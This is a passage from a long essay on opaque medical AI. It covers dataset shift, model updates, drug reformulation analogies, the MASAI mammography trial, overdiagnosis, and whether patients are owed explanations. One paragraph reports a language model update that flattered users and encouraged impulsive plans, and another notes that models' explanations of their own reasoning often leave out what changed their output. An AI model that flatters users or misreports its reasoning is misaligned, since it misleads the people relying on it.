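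London's conditions partly meet the objection, since they include tests on several data sets and continued auditing after a model enters practice. Grote's point is strong against anyone who would accept a single successful trial without further testing.

### Explanation or local testing

Like Chan, Blackman and Veerapen reply to Grote that openness about how developers built a model would reveal such weaknesses, even without an explanation of each output.

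The Epic model supports this. A hospital that had known about the billing codes would have had good reason to doubt the advertised accuracy, even without understanding the model's weights. The other cases support it less well. De Dombal's team published its methods, and a careful reader could have noticed the missing diseases, but could not have learned from the paper how Danes describe their pain. A full account of the retinopathy model's development would not have mentioned the lighting in a Thai clinic either. Openness helps a hospital know what to ask about, but somebody still has to check how the system performs on the hospital's own patients.

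Grote agrees with more of this than the exchange suggests, writing that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new data. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output, can expose glaring mistakes, such as reliance on a letter printed on an X-ray. But each map explains only one image and is too coarse to show how the model works as a whole. Grote prefers models designed from the start so that people can follow at least some of their steps.

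The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a harder case, because its ratings would have matched the records of any hospital that also sent those patients straight to intensive care.

Lasko and colleagues trace the difficulty to the original 1997 research. The researchers had data on who survived with the usual hospital care, but they wanted to know who could safely be treated at home. They stated that they were assuming the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients. That assumption was false for people with asthma. Later writers who had read only Caruana's 2015 paper overlooked the stated assumption and blamed machine learning for missing the context.

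Caruana's remedy was a readable model in which doctors could correct the weight for asthma. London blames the use of the model rather than its predictions, and adds that asthma is only the most obvious example of the problem. Everyone in the data had received some treatment, and sicker people had often received more.

London's point shows why correcting the odd-looking weights isn't enough. Suppose 30% of patients over 80 would die if sent home, but 15% die in hospital, where the average for all patients is 10%. The model gives the over-80s a risk of 15%. Doctors would expect their risk to be above average, so nobody corrects the figure, even though it is half the risk they would face at home.

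Reading the weights was still useful, because one absurd result alerted people to a mistake that affected many other results. But the remedy was to ask which questions the data could answer. Inferring how patients fare at home from records of hospital patients requires strong assumptions, and a readable model contains no more information about this than an opaque one. Lasko and colleagues similarly criticize the 2015 work for adjusting the weights instead of questioning the assumption.

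Local testing is therefore the better remedy for a fall in accuracy at a new hospital, because it can reveal the fall whatever the cause. It does not protect against a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

### Detecting a shift in use

Local testing requires confirmed diagnoses, which take time and money to collect. If 2% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 5,000 records to include 100 who are ill. Even then, if the model finds 90 of the 100, its true sensitivity could be from about 83% to 94%. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of poor model performance that a hospital can measure without knowing who is ill.

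Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, describe a method that also tries to identify the kind of shift:

1. The software compares new images with a reference set in two ways. It looks at the diagnostic model's outputs, and at numerical summaries of the images that a separate network produces.
2. If it finds a difference, it estimates how common the disease is among the new patients, and draws a new sample from the reference set with the same proportion.
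3. It then compares the images again. If the difference has gone, the disease has simply become more or less common. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed, perhaps because of a new scanner.

The two problems need different corrections. Adjusting the odds, as in the general practice example, works when only the frequency of the disease has changed, but it can make matters worse when the scanner has changed.

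Roschewitz and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 images, it correctly identified a change in disease frequency 91% of the time on average. Using both comparisons in the first step was important because, with 1,000 chest X-rays, the image summaries alone detected every change in scanner or in the ratio of men to women, but only 65% of changes in disease frequency.

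These are good results, but the researchers created the shifts by choosing which images to include, and real hospitals may change in less tidy ways. The method checks for changes in the images and in how common the disease is, so it would not reveal that doctors had started to define the disease differently. It also could not have found the flaw in the pneumonia model, whose data had not shifted.

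In 2025, a Toronto team reported applying a similar approach to written records from more than 143,000 patients at seven hospitals over ten years. Their system detected shifts without using data on the patients' outcomes. Some shifts came from the pandemic and some from a new laboratory test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. When doctors ordered fewer of certain other blood tests, the model became less accurate for some groups, including people with lung disease. The team also found that updating the model whenever the system detected a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged.

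Finlayson (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that noticing the warning and acting on it usually falls to clinicians, and asks whether they are prepared. The simplest thing for them to watch is the share of patients the model flags. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast screening AI that had not been changed but started recalling three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the mammography machines, an increase that is hard to miss.

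A fall in a model's sensitivity is harder to notice than a fall in its specificity. In a general practice where 2% of patients are ill, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 11.6% of patients. If its specificity fell to 70%, it would flag 31.2%, and the staff would soon complain. If its sensitivity fell to 50% instead, it would flag 10.8%, and the practice would probably not notice that the model was missing half of the ill patients.

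## Reformulated phenytoin and updated models

When a hospital finds that dataset shift has made a model less accurate, the usual remedy is to update the model. The bioethicist Marco Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, argues that the comparison with unexplained drugs fails here. Doctors can rely on such a drug because "the mechanism of a drug is constant". If it affects two patients differently, the patients differ, and the drug has not "changed its mind". An AI system may keep changing after approval, so its past record may not describe what it does now.

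Stier is right about the molecule. But patients swallow a manufactured product that contains other ingredients as well, and manufacturers sometimes change them.

### The Brisbane capsules

Phenytoin prevents epileptic seizures. Doctors aim for a blood level of 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre. Above that range, according to *Antiepileptic drugs in critically ill patients*, people often slur their speech and lose coordination, and at levels over 50 to 60 the drug can itself cause seizures.

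In 1968, doctors in Brisbane saw signs of phenytoin poisoning in patients taking their usual doses of one brand. *Are Excipients Inert?* (Amaral Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018) describes how Bochner and colleagues traced the cause. The manufacturer had replaced the capsules' filler, calcium sulphate, with lactose, and patients absorbed much more phenytoin from the new capsules. Patients taking the old capsules had been excreting some of the drug in their faeces. Bochner's team also found that almost 25% of the phenytoin in the old capsules had changed in solubility before patients took it.

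The fault was therefore in the old capsules, which delivered less phenytoin than the labeled dose. Doctors had presumably set each patient's dose by how well it worked, so when the manufacturer unknowingly corrected the fault, those doses became too high.

A modest rise in absorption could poison people because the liver removes phenytoin at a limited rate:

rate of removal = maximum rate × blood level ÷ (blood level + K),

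where K is the level at which the liver works at half its maximum rate. The blood level settles when removal equals absorption. Suppose a patient takes 400 milligrams a day, has a maximum rate of 500 milligrams a day and a K of 10. If a quarter of the dose passes through unabsorbed, the level settles at 15, in the middle of the target range. If the patient absorbs the whole dose, it settles at 40. A third more drug has raised the level to nearly three times what it was, although phenytoin acts on the brain exactly as before.

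Bochner's team suspected that the phenytoin had turned into a poorly soluble calcium salt. Amaral Silva and colleagues tested this and found that the dry powders did not react, even after days at 40°C. When they added water, the mixture gave off heat and formed crystals. Moisture from the air may have started the reaction in the original capsules, but nobody has confirmed that.

Amaral Silva and colleagues also made capsules with each filler and compared how quickly the drug dissolved in water. The comparison gave a similarity score of 52, and the FDA treats scores from 50 to 100 as similar. The result suggests that a simple laboratory test could miss a difference that matters in patients, although these were not the 1968 capsules.

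### What drug makers must show

Digoxin, a heart drug, had the same problem. *Bioequivalence* traces public concern to digoxin poisonings in the early 1970s. A British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally made its tablets easier to absorb.

Researchers now compare two versions of a drug by measuring how much of each reaches people's blood. Under a rule the FDA set out in 1992, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80% and 125%. A new tablet that delivers about 10% more of the drug to the blood would fail if the interval ran from 95% to 128%.

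Under American regulations (eCFR), a company needs approval before it sells a drug with a changed formula, including changed inactive ingredients, apart from some lesser changes. Some changes require studies showing that the drug is equivalent to the version made without the change (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). According to FDA's *SUPAC-IR Questions and Answers about SUPAC-IR Guidance*, a company needs prior approval even to replace one tablet colour with another, though it can remove a colour and mention this in its next annual report.

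The FDA is stricter about drugs whose helpful and harmful doses are close together. Zhang (2024) explains that the FDA recommends a study of absorption in people after any change in these drugs' ingredients above the lowest of three levels. In March 2026, the FDA asked for comments on this series of guidances.

Even a change that passes these tests can cause trouble. In July 2018 Pfizer announced a minor change to the fillers in its New Zealand phenytoin capsules. The new capsules were bioequivalent to the old ones, but Pfizer advised doctors to measure patients' blood levels 7 to 10 days after the switch. Medsafe's *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change* (2019) reports that three patients then had seizures after long periods without any, and all three had low phenytoin levels. One had the seizure before the blood test. Another had a low result after four days and took a higher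 dose, but still had a life-threatening seizure.

Thousands of New Zealanders were taking these capsules, so a few might have had seizures that year anyway. The low levels make the new capsules a plausible cause, but don't prove it.

A larger dispute began in France in 2017, when Merck replaced the lactose in its thyroid hormone tablets, Levothyrox, with mannitol and citric acid. French regulators had asked for tablets that kept their strength better. More than two million people took the drug, and thousands reported symptoms such as tiredness and headaches. The new tablets had passed a bioequivalence trial in healthy volunteers. In 2019 Didier Concordet and colleagues pointed out that more than half of those volunteers had individual results outside the range that the average had to meet.

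This does not show that the new tablets made people ill. The same person absorbs different amounts from identical tablets on different days, and news coverage may have led people to blame the tablets for symptoms they would have had anyway. But a trial that compares averages can't show that every patient can switch safely. *Blood Phenytoin Concentrations Produced by Ingestion of Three Different Phenytoin Preparations*, by Appleton, Eadie and colleagues, likewise found three brands equivalent in general but not for every patient.

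Drugs therefore stay the same partly because the law requires it. Stier's contrast is weaker than it looks, because regulators could impose similar requirements on software.

### How a model changes

A diagnostic model can change in several ways while keeping its name:

- The developer retrains it on newer data, which alters the weights.
- The developer or the hospital moves the alarm threshold and leaves the weights as they are.
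- The product relies on another company's language model, and that company replaces it.
- The model learns continuously from new patients.

Only the last of these makes a model adaptive in Stier's sense. Stier expects future decision-support systems to be adaptive, but Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) note in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* that retraining after release is currently reported for few approved devices. Most changes are released as a new version of a locked model.

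Locking a model does not guarantee steady results either. Stier points out that a fixed algorithm may search databases whose contents change. The breast screening model's recalls tripled even though the model itself had not changed.

In 2019 Boris Babic and colleagues called the dilemma this creates for regulators the "update problem". If regulators approve only a fixed version, they must either leave patients with an ageing model or review every improvement, but letting the model change freely means approving versions they have never examined. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to put more effort into monitoring the risks of models in use.

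Users may not know that anything has changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A medical product built on a vendor's language model can change in the same way unless the product's maker keeps it on a fixed version, but vendors eventually retire old versions.

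### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose two versions of a model each answer 900 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly. Each makes 100 mistakes. If both are wrong about a patient, they give the same wrong answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × shared mistakes.

If a model is 90% accurate on yes-or-no diagnoses for the same 1,000 patients before and after an update, each version makes 100 mistakes. If the versions make the same mistakes, they never disagree. If they share none, they disagree about 200 patients, so one patient in five gets a different answer after the update even though the reported accuracy stays at 90%. If the mistakes are independent, the versions share about ten and disagree about 180 patients.

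Real versions usually share more mistakes than that, because their training data overlap and some cases are hard for all of them. Bilionis and colleagues used records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to measure how often a model's predictions changed when it was retrained. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar in a week. They divided the records into six periods and retrained the model as each new batch was added. Between 0 and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next.

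At the top of that range, an update would change the answer for 70 of every 1,000 cases. Some of those changes would be corrections, which are the purpose of updating. Retraining on all past data gave an average area under the curve of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 for a model that was never updated. Both scores are poor, and versions of a poor model can disagree more often than versions of an accurate one. Two versions that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases.

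Bilionis and colleagues also compared different models with nearly the best performance on the same data and found that they disagreed with one another on roughly 20 to 32% of predictions. Replacing a model with an equally accurate one of a different design might therefore change far more answers than retraining the old one.

By one measure, predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The gap is small, but the researchers found that such differences did not always show up in overall accuracy.

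The model in this study was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight that anyone can read and adds up the results. Updates can therefore change the answers of readable models as well as opaque ones, though with a readable model a doctor can look up which weights have changed.

### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's details and the model suggests one diagnosis. After an update, a second patient arrives with the same symptoms and history, and the model suggests a different one. The doctor cannot tell whether the model has improved or got worse on such patients.

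People who work with a model learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and models dropped after updates, before people adjusted. Similarly, in Brisbane, better capsules hurt patients whose doses suited the old ones. A doctor who has learned to ignore a model's alarms on blurred scans because they are often false may keep ignoring them after an update makes them reliable.

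Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and clinical guidelines change too. Hatherley replies to this objection that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that learning a little more seldom changes a person's judgement as erratically as retraining can change a model, and that a model affects far more decisions. The first point needs qualifying because language models now also answer questions about their reasoning, though the experiments described earlier showed that their answers often leave out what changed the output.

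Hatherley finds none of the available remedies sufficient. Heat maps and similar explanations describe only the current version. Developers could build tools that explain the difference between two versions, but these would be approximations too, and might make users overconfident. Developers could also issue an "update card" with each version, listing new error rates and known weaknesses. The cards would be hard to keep up if the model changed every other day, and a general description might not help with a particular patient.

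Another remedy is to limit how much an update may change. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

In the example with no shared mistakes, the new version keeps 800 of the old version's 900 correct answers, so the score is 89%. A developer can train for a higher score, but this tends to reduce the improvement in accuracy. Calculating the score also requires knowing the correct answers, and doctors do not agree on a single definition of some conditions, such as sepsis.

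Reliabilists would test the new version without requiring an explanation of why it differs. Hatherley objects that such a test measures only the model, while patients depend on what doctors do with it. This objection is a good reason to test doctors and the new version together, but a weaker reason to require an explanation, because a trial could show whether doctors adapt to the update without one. Hatherley suggests that, until better remedies exist, interpretable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes work, but accepts that only evidence can show whether they lead to better results.

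### Which updates to announce

A hospital that received a notice about every small change would soon stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, therefore propose a threshold. The company chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy, stability across groups of patients and resistance to drift, and records them when the model enters use. After each update it measures them again:

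if distance (measurements at launch, measurements now) > threshold, tell the users.

A second, stricter set of limits covers changes so large that the company must withdraw the version or have it reassessed.

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a model that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, and the company retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly. But the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and experienced staff notice that its night-time alerts have changed. Ferrario and Hatherley would use a short on-screen banner to tell users that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with details one click away.

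The rule depends heavily on what the company measures. If it measures only sensitivity and specificity, two versions that match on both are at distance zero, even if they disagree about 200 patients in 1,000. To detect such disagreements, the company would have to run both versions on the same stored cases and count the changed answers, in total and for each group of patients. This takes little work and does not require knowing which version is right.

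Measuring from launch keeps many small updates from adding up unnoticed. It suits long-serving staff better than a doctor who joined last month and has only known a recent version. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the threshold to be set case by case and have not yet tested whether such notices help doctors.

### Copies that drift apart

Hatherley and Robert Sparrow pointed out in 2023 that copies of one model can also diverge. If two hospitals each retrain their copy on data from their own patients, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for the same patient details. Even copies retrained on the same data can differ if they receive it in a different order.

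Retraining a model locally may make that copy more accurate in its own hospital, but it makes a result from one hospital weaker evidence about the others, as with Epic's revised sepsis model. If 200 hospitals retrain their copies every month, they create 2,400 versions a year under one name, and a trial at one hospital tests at most a few of them. A maker of generic phenytoin has to show that its capsules match a reference product. Hospitals could do something similar by running every copy on a shared set of cases and reporting how much its answers differ from those of the version tested in the trial.

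### American and European rules on updates

Since 2022 American law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each version. It can then release versions that follow the plan without submitting a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

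This is a reasonable answer to the update problem, because the regulator examines the method of changing the model before the changes happen. But drug law requires a company to show that a reformulated drug matches the old one, while a company updating a model has to show that it performs acceptably, which is possible even if the model gives many patients a different answer than before.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. As Ferrario and Hatherley summarise it, a high-risk system needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes, or if an unplanned change affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

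The American law lets the FDA require labelling that covers the planned changes, and a notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The FDA's non-binding guidance also recommends that companies tell users about updates. The European Act requires the instructions for use to describe changes planned from the start. A company could comply with either law and still leave a doctor unaware that an overnight update had changed the device's advice for a particular group of patients.

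Ferrario and Hatherley describe how this could go wrong in the stroke example. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it follows the model's advice to keep an elderly patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The company can show that the model stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the model was installed, but neither can show that the doctor knew the model had changed.

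## AI-supported mammography and the difference between a diagnosis and a treatment

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, avoided the update problem by testing a single version of its software, Transpara 1.7.0, on women in southwest Sweden. ScreenPoint Medical, the Dutch company that makes Transpara, keeps the code private, so the radiologists were working with an opaque model.

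### How the AI sorted and marked mammograms

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how MASAI changed this for half the women:

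1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to study the images before switching the marks on.
4. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. The instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

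A computer assigned the women at random. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which procedure to use, so they knew when the AI was being tested and may have read more carefully then. They could not have added false cancers to the count, though, because pathologists confirmed each one from tissue.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
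| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

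The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Some are cancers that radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The investigators set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result met that standard.

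*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release reprinted by ecancer, goes further and presents the 12% reduction as established. It also highlights a fall in aggressive types of interval cancer, from 59 to 43, but that too could be due to chance.

Most of these results concern detection or staff time. False alarms affect women directly, through worry and further tests, but their rate was the same in both groups. The rate of interval cancers comes closest to a measure of health, because these cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. It is still a surrogate endpoint for what women care about most, which is whether they live longer or avoid harsher treatment.

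MASAI was far too small to detect an effect on breast cancer deaths. If two women in every 1,000 would otherwise die of breast cancer during the follow-up, and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 740,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The case that AI-supported screening saves lives therefore depends on older evidence that mammography reduces breast cancer deaths, and on the extra cancers found with AI being the same kind that mammography already finds.

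### Sixty-five extra cancers

Two large randomized groups should develop about the same number of cancers. In MASAI, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group during and after screening. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared later.

Chance may account for some of the remaining 65. Others may be cancers that would have appeared after the two-year follow-up, in which case it was useful for the AI to find them early. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning real cancers that would never have troubled the woman.

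South Korean doctors overdiagnosed thyroid cancer on a large scale. In 1999 the government began a national screening programme for several cancers. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a neck ultrasound as a cheap extra. Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in 2014 that doctors had diagnosed thyroid cancer in more than 40,000 people in 2011, at 15 times the 1993 rate. Deaths from the disease hardly changed, although they should have fallen if doctors had been catching thousands of dangerous cancers early.

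Nearly all the patients had some or all of their thyroid removed, and most then needed hormone tablets for life. About one in ten developed problems controlling their calcium levels, and one in fifty had a paralysed vocal cord. The diagnoses were accurate, since the patients did have cancer cells in their thyroids, but perhaps a third of adults have such cells and most of them never find out. After a group of doctors spoke out against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

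The evidence on overdiagnosis in MASAI is mixed. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a harmless cancer would also be small and not have spread. Grade I tumours, which look the least aggressive under the microscope, increased the most, from 67 to 100.

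However, the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) than the standard group, and critics of screening worry most about these. It also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the standard group. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI found dangerous cancers early, fewer women in that group should have large or advanced cancers in the following years.

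### Biopsies and doctors' opinions as labels

A pathologist can see that cells are cancerous but usually cannot tell whether a particular small cancer would have caused harm, and once treatment removes it, nobody can find out. A model trained on biopsy results therefore learns to find cancer as pathologists define it, which is a proxy for cancer that would cause harm.

Overdiagnosis can even make a model look better. If all 65 extra cancers in MASAI were harmless, leaving them out would reduce sensitivity in the AI group from 80.5% to 76.9% and cut its advantage over standard reading by more than half.

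Scoring models against biopsy results can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 100 women have cancer on biopsy, and 30 of the cancers would never cause harm. One model finds 63 of the 70 harmful cancers and 27 of the 30 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 90%. Another finds 68 harmful cancers and 12 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 80%. A developer comparing sensitivity would choose the first model, although the second finds more of the harmful cancers and would lead to fewer women being treated needlessly.

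Labels based on doctors' opinions also include the doctors' mistakes. If eye specialists label the photographs, a model gets a perfect score by agreeing with them every time, even when they are wrong. A model that detected a disease the specialists had overlooked would lose marks for a false alarm.

Researchers can discover overdiagnosis only by following groups of people over time, as they do in a drug trial. An explanation of the AI's output would not reveal it. A heat map of a harmless thyroid cancer would mark the right place, and a surgeon who checked would find a tumour there.

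### From result to benefit

Because a diagnosis helps only if people act on it, the benefit of a more sensitive test is roughly

extra cases found × share whose doctor acts × share who get treated × share of those treated who do better because of it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. The current test finds 70 of them and a new model finds 90. Doctors act on 16 of the 20 extra cases, and 12 of those patients complete the treatment. If earlier treatment prevents serious illness in one patient in ten, the new model helps about one person in 10,000.

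The rise in sensitivity from 70% to 90% would look impressive in a journal, but if specificity fell by one percentage point at the same time, 99 more healthy people would get a false alarm. The health service could also have helped about one person by keeping the old test and ensuring doctors acted on every correct result instead of four in five.

A trial at six American hospitals, reported by Perry Wilson and colleagues in 2021, shows how an accurate diagnosis can fail to help. It tested automatic alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 6,030 patients. The software applied a published rule to each patient's creatinine results, so any doctor could check why an alert had appeared. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients whose doctors received alerts had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of patients whose doctors did not receive them.

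At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. Those hospitals had only 765 patients in the trial, so chance may have contributed. Still, the alerts were correct and fully explained, and a study of their accuracy would not have shown that they might be useless or harmful.

### Do doctors use opaque advice badly?

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) base their case against London on the gap between a model's accuracy and its benefit to patients. They accept that the comparison with aspirin and lithium is a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque models. But they think doctors may be right to prefer a less accurate model that they can understand, because patients benefit only if the doctor interprets the output well.

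People often handle advice from software badly. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to keep rejecting a program's advice even after watching it perform well. Experts are especially prone to this, and it is more common when the program seems opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also respond to London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, by arguing that a blanket preference for accurate models may be one too.

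An interpretable model that flags fewer ill patients than an opaque one can still help more of them if doctors act on its alarms more often. For example, if an opaque model flags 95 of 100 ill patients and doctors act on 70% of those alarms, about 67 patients get help. If an interpretable model flags only 90 but doctors act on 85% of the alarms, about 77 do.

But those percentages are invented, and real ones could favour the opaque model. Explanations may not make doctors much better at deciding which alarms to trust. Blackman and Veerapen point to findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and that inaccurate ones can mislead them.

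A trial of the whole process includes the doctors' reactions to the AI. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the AI flagged as extra-high risk, despite instructions to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had dismissed too many correct warnings, the trial would have found fewer cancers. The objection is therefore strong against adopting a model on its accuracy alone, but much weaker against London, who asks for such trials.

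A trial does this only for the arrangement it tested. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased cancer detection by 4%. In the other, from South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support increased it by 14%. The studies used the software in different ways, and the reviewers advise against averaging their results.

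The gain can also change with doctors' experience. In MASAI it was about 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the AI. All 16 were breast radiologists, and most had years of screening experience. A hospital with less experienced staff may get a different result from the same software.

MASAI also does not settle whether Hatherley and colleagues are right about readable models, because it compared an opaque model with no model. Testing their claim would require a trial that compares outcomes for patients whose doctors use an opaque model with outcomes for patients whose doctors use a readable one.

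### Counting the same fever twice

A doctor usually has to combine the model's output with the patient's symptoms, the examination and other tests. Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that this is one reason to require explanations.

The usual rule for combining evidence is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it.

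Suppose one in ten patients with certain symptoms has a serious infection, so the odds are 1 to 9. A model gives a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

The doctor then sees that the patient has a fever, which is three times as common in people with the infection, and multiplies the odds by 3. They become 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. But the model had already used the patient's temperature, so its ratio of 6 reflects the fever. The probability is still 40%, and a doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient only because the fever was counted twice.

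A doctor can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the model had not used the temperature, and the fever was independent of what it did use, 67% would be correct. A doctor who assumed that the 40% already included the effect of the fever would not raise it, and might send the patient home.

A list of the model's inputs would prevent the simplest errors of this kind, and a company can publish one without explaining how the model works. The list isn't a complete solution, because a model may detect the fever indirectly. If nurses give paracetamol to feverish patients, a model whose inputs include the medication record has some information about temperature even if temperature isn't an input.

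Developers could instead measure how informative the model's result is among patients known to have a fever. In the example, that likelihood ratio would be 2. The fever raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the model's result raises them to 6:9, which is again a probability of 40%. This method requires data and not an explanation, but developers cannot use it for every combination of findings. In the remaining cases, an explanation that correctly showed the doctor how much the fever had contributed to the result would be useful, which is the best support for Holm's view.

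Drugs do not create this problem. An antibiotic kills the same bacteria even if the doctor misjudged how likely an infection was and prescribed it for a bad reason. A diagnostic result is evidence, and it can mislead a doctor who does not know what it has in common with the other evidence.

### Are patients owed an explanation?

Chan thinks doctors should be able to explain a diagnosis even if the model behind it is reliable. Patients who hear why the doctor believes bad news are less likely to deny it and may be more willing to tolerate the side effects of treatment. Answering their questions also shows respect. Chan accepts the use of an opaque model as a "co-pilot", where the doctor confirms the result independently, and for consenting patients who are so ill that they have little to lose.

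Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already give diagnoses they cannot fully explain. An idiopathic disease has no known cause. A doctor makes a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out the alternatives, without a test that positively identifies the disease. Blackman and Veerapen found no one arguing that patients with these diagnoses cannot give informed consent to treatment, and they suspect a double standard between AI and doctors.

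The comparison answers a demand for causes, but Chan is asking for the evidence behind a diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses idiopathic lung scarring cannot say why the lungs scarred, but can show the patient the scan and list the causes that tests have ruled out. With an opaque model, the evidence for the diagnosis is missing, and the patient cannot ask whether the doctor has overlooked something.

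Chan's objection is weaker in breast screening, where the AI helps to decide whom to recall, but a woman learns that she has cancer from a biopsy, which her doctor can explain. The objection is stronger when doctors start treatment based on the prediction, as they might after a sepsis warning, because there may be no time for a confirming test.

Holm discusses an imagined case in which an opaque system advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. The system predicts the side effects but cannot give a reason for recommending this over a smaller operation. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a model because it is accurate, but thinks accuracy is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

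If an AI system recommended one operation over another, a woman would certainly be entitled to more than the recommendation itself. But an explanation can be wrong, as was the one surgeons could give their patients for radical mastectomy. The patient most needs to know how women like her fared after each operation, and a trial can show this even if nobody can explain the recommendation. If nobody has compared the operations in such women, she has good grounds for refusing.

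Patients also differ in what they want. Chan quotes a transplant survivor who says that not everyone wants a lot of information, and Hatherley and colleagues mention citizens' juries that valued explanations less in healthcare than in other fields. Even if most people preferred accuracy, a doctor would still have a duty to the patient who asks why. The doctor should at least be able to tell that patient how often the model is wrong and what other evidence supports the diagnosis.

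### Simulated patients

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models to work like a panel of doctors. It starts with a short patient description, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to give a diagnosis. The study's cases include 304 very difficult ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these difficult cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that the system cut the estimated cost of testing. Park also reports the criticism that hospitals would normally give the difficult cases to specialists.

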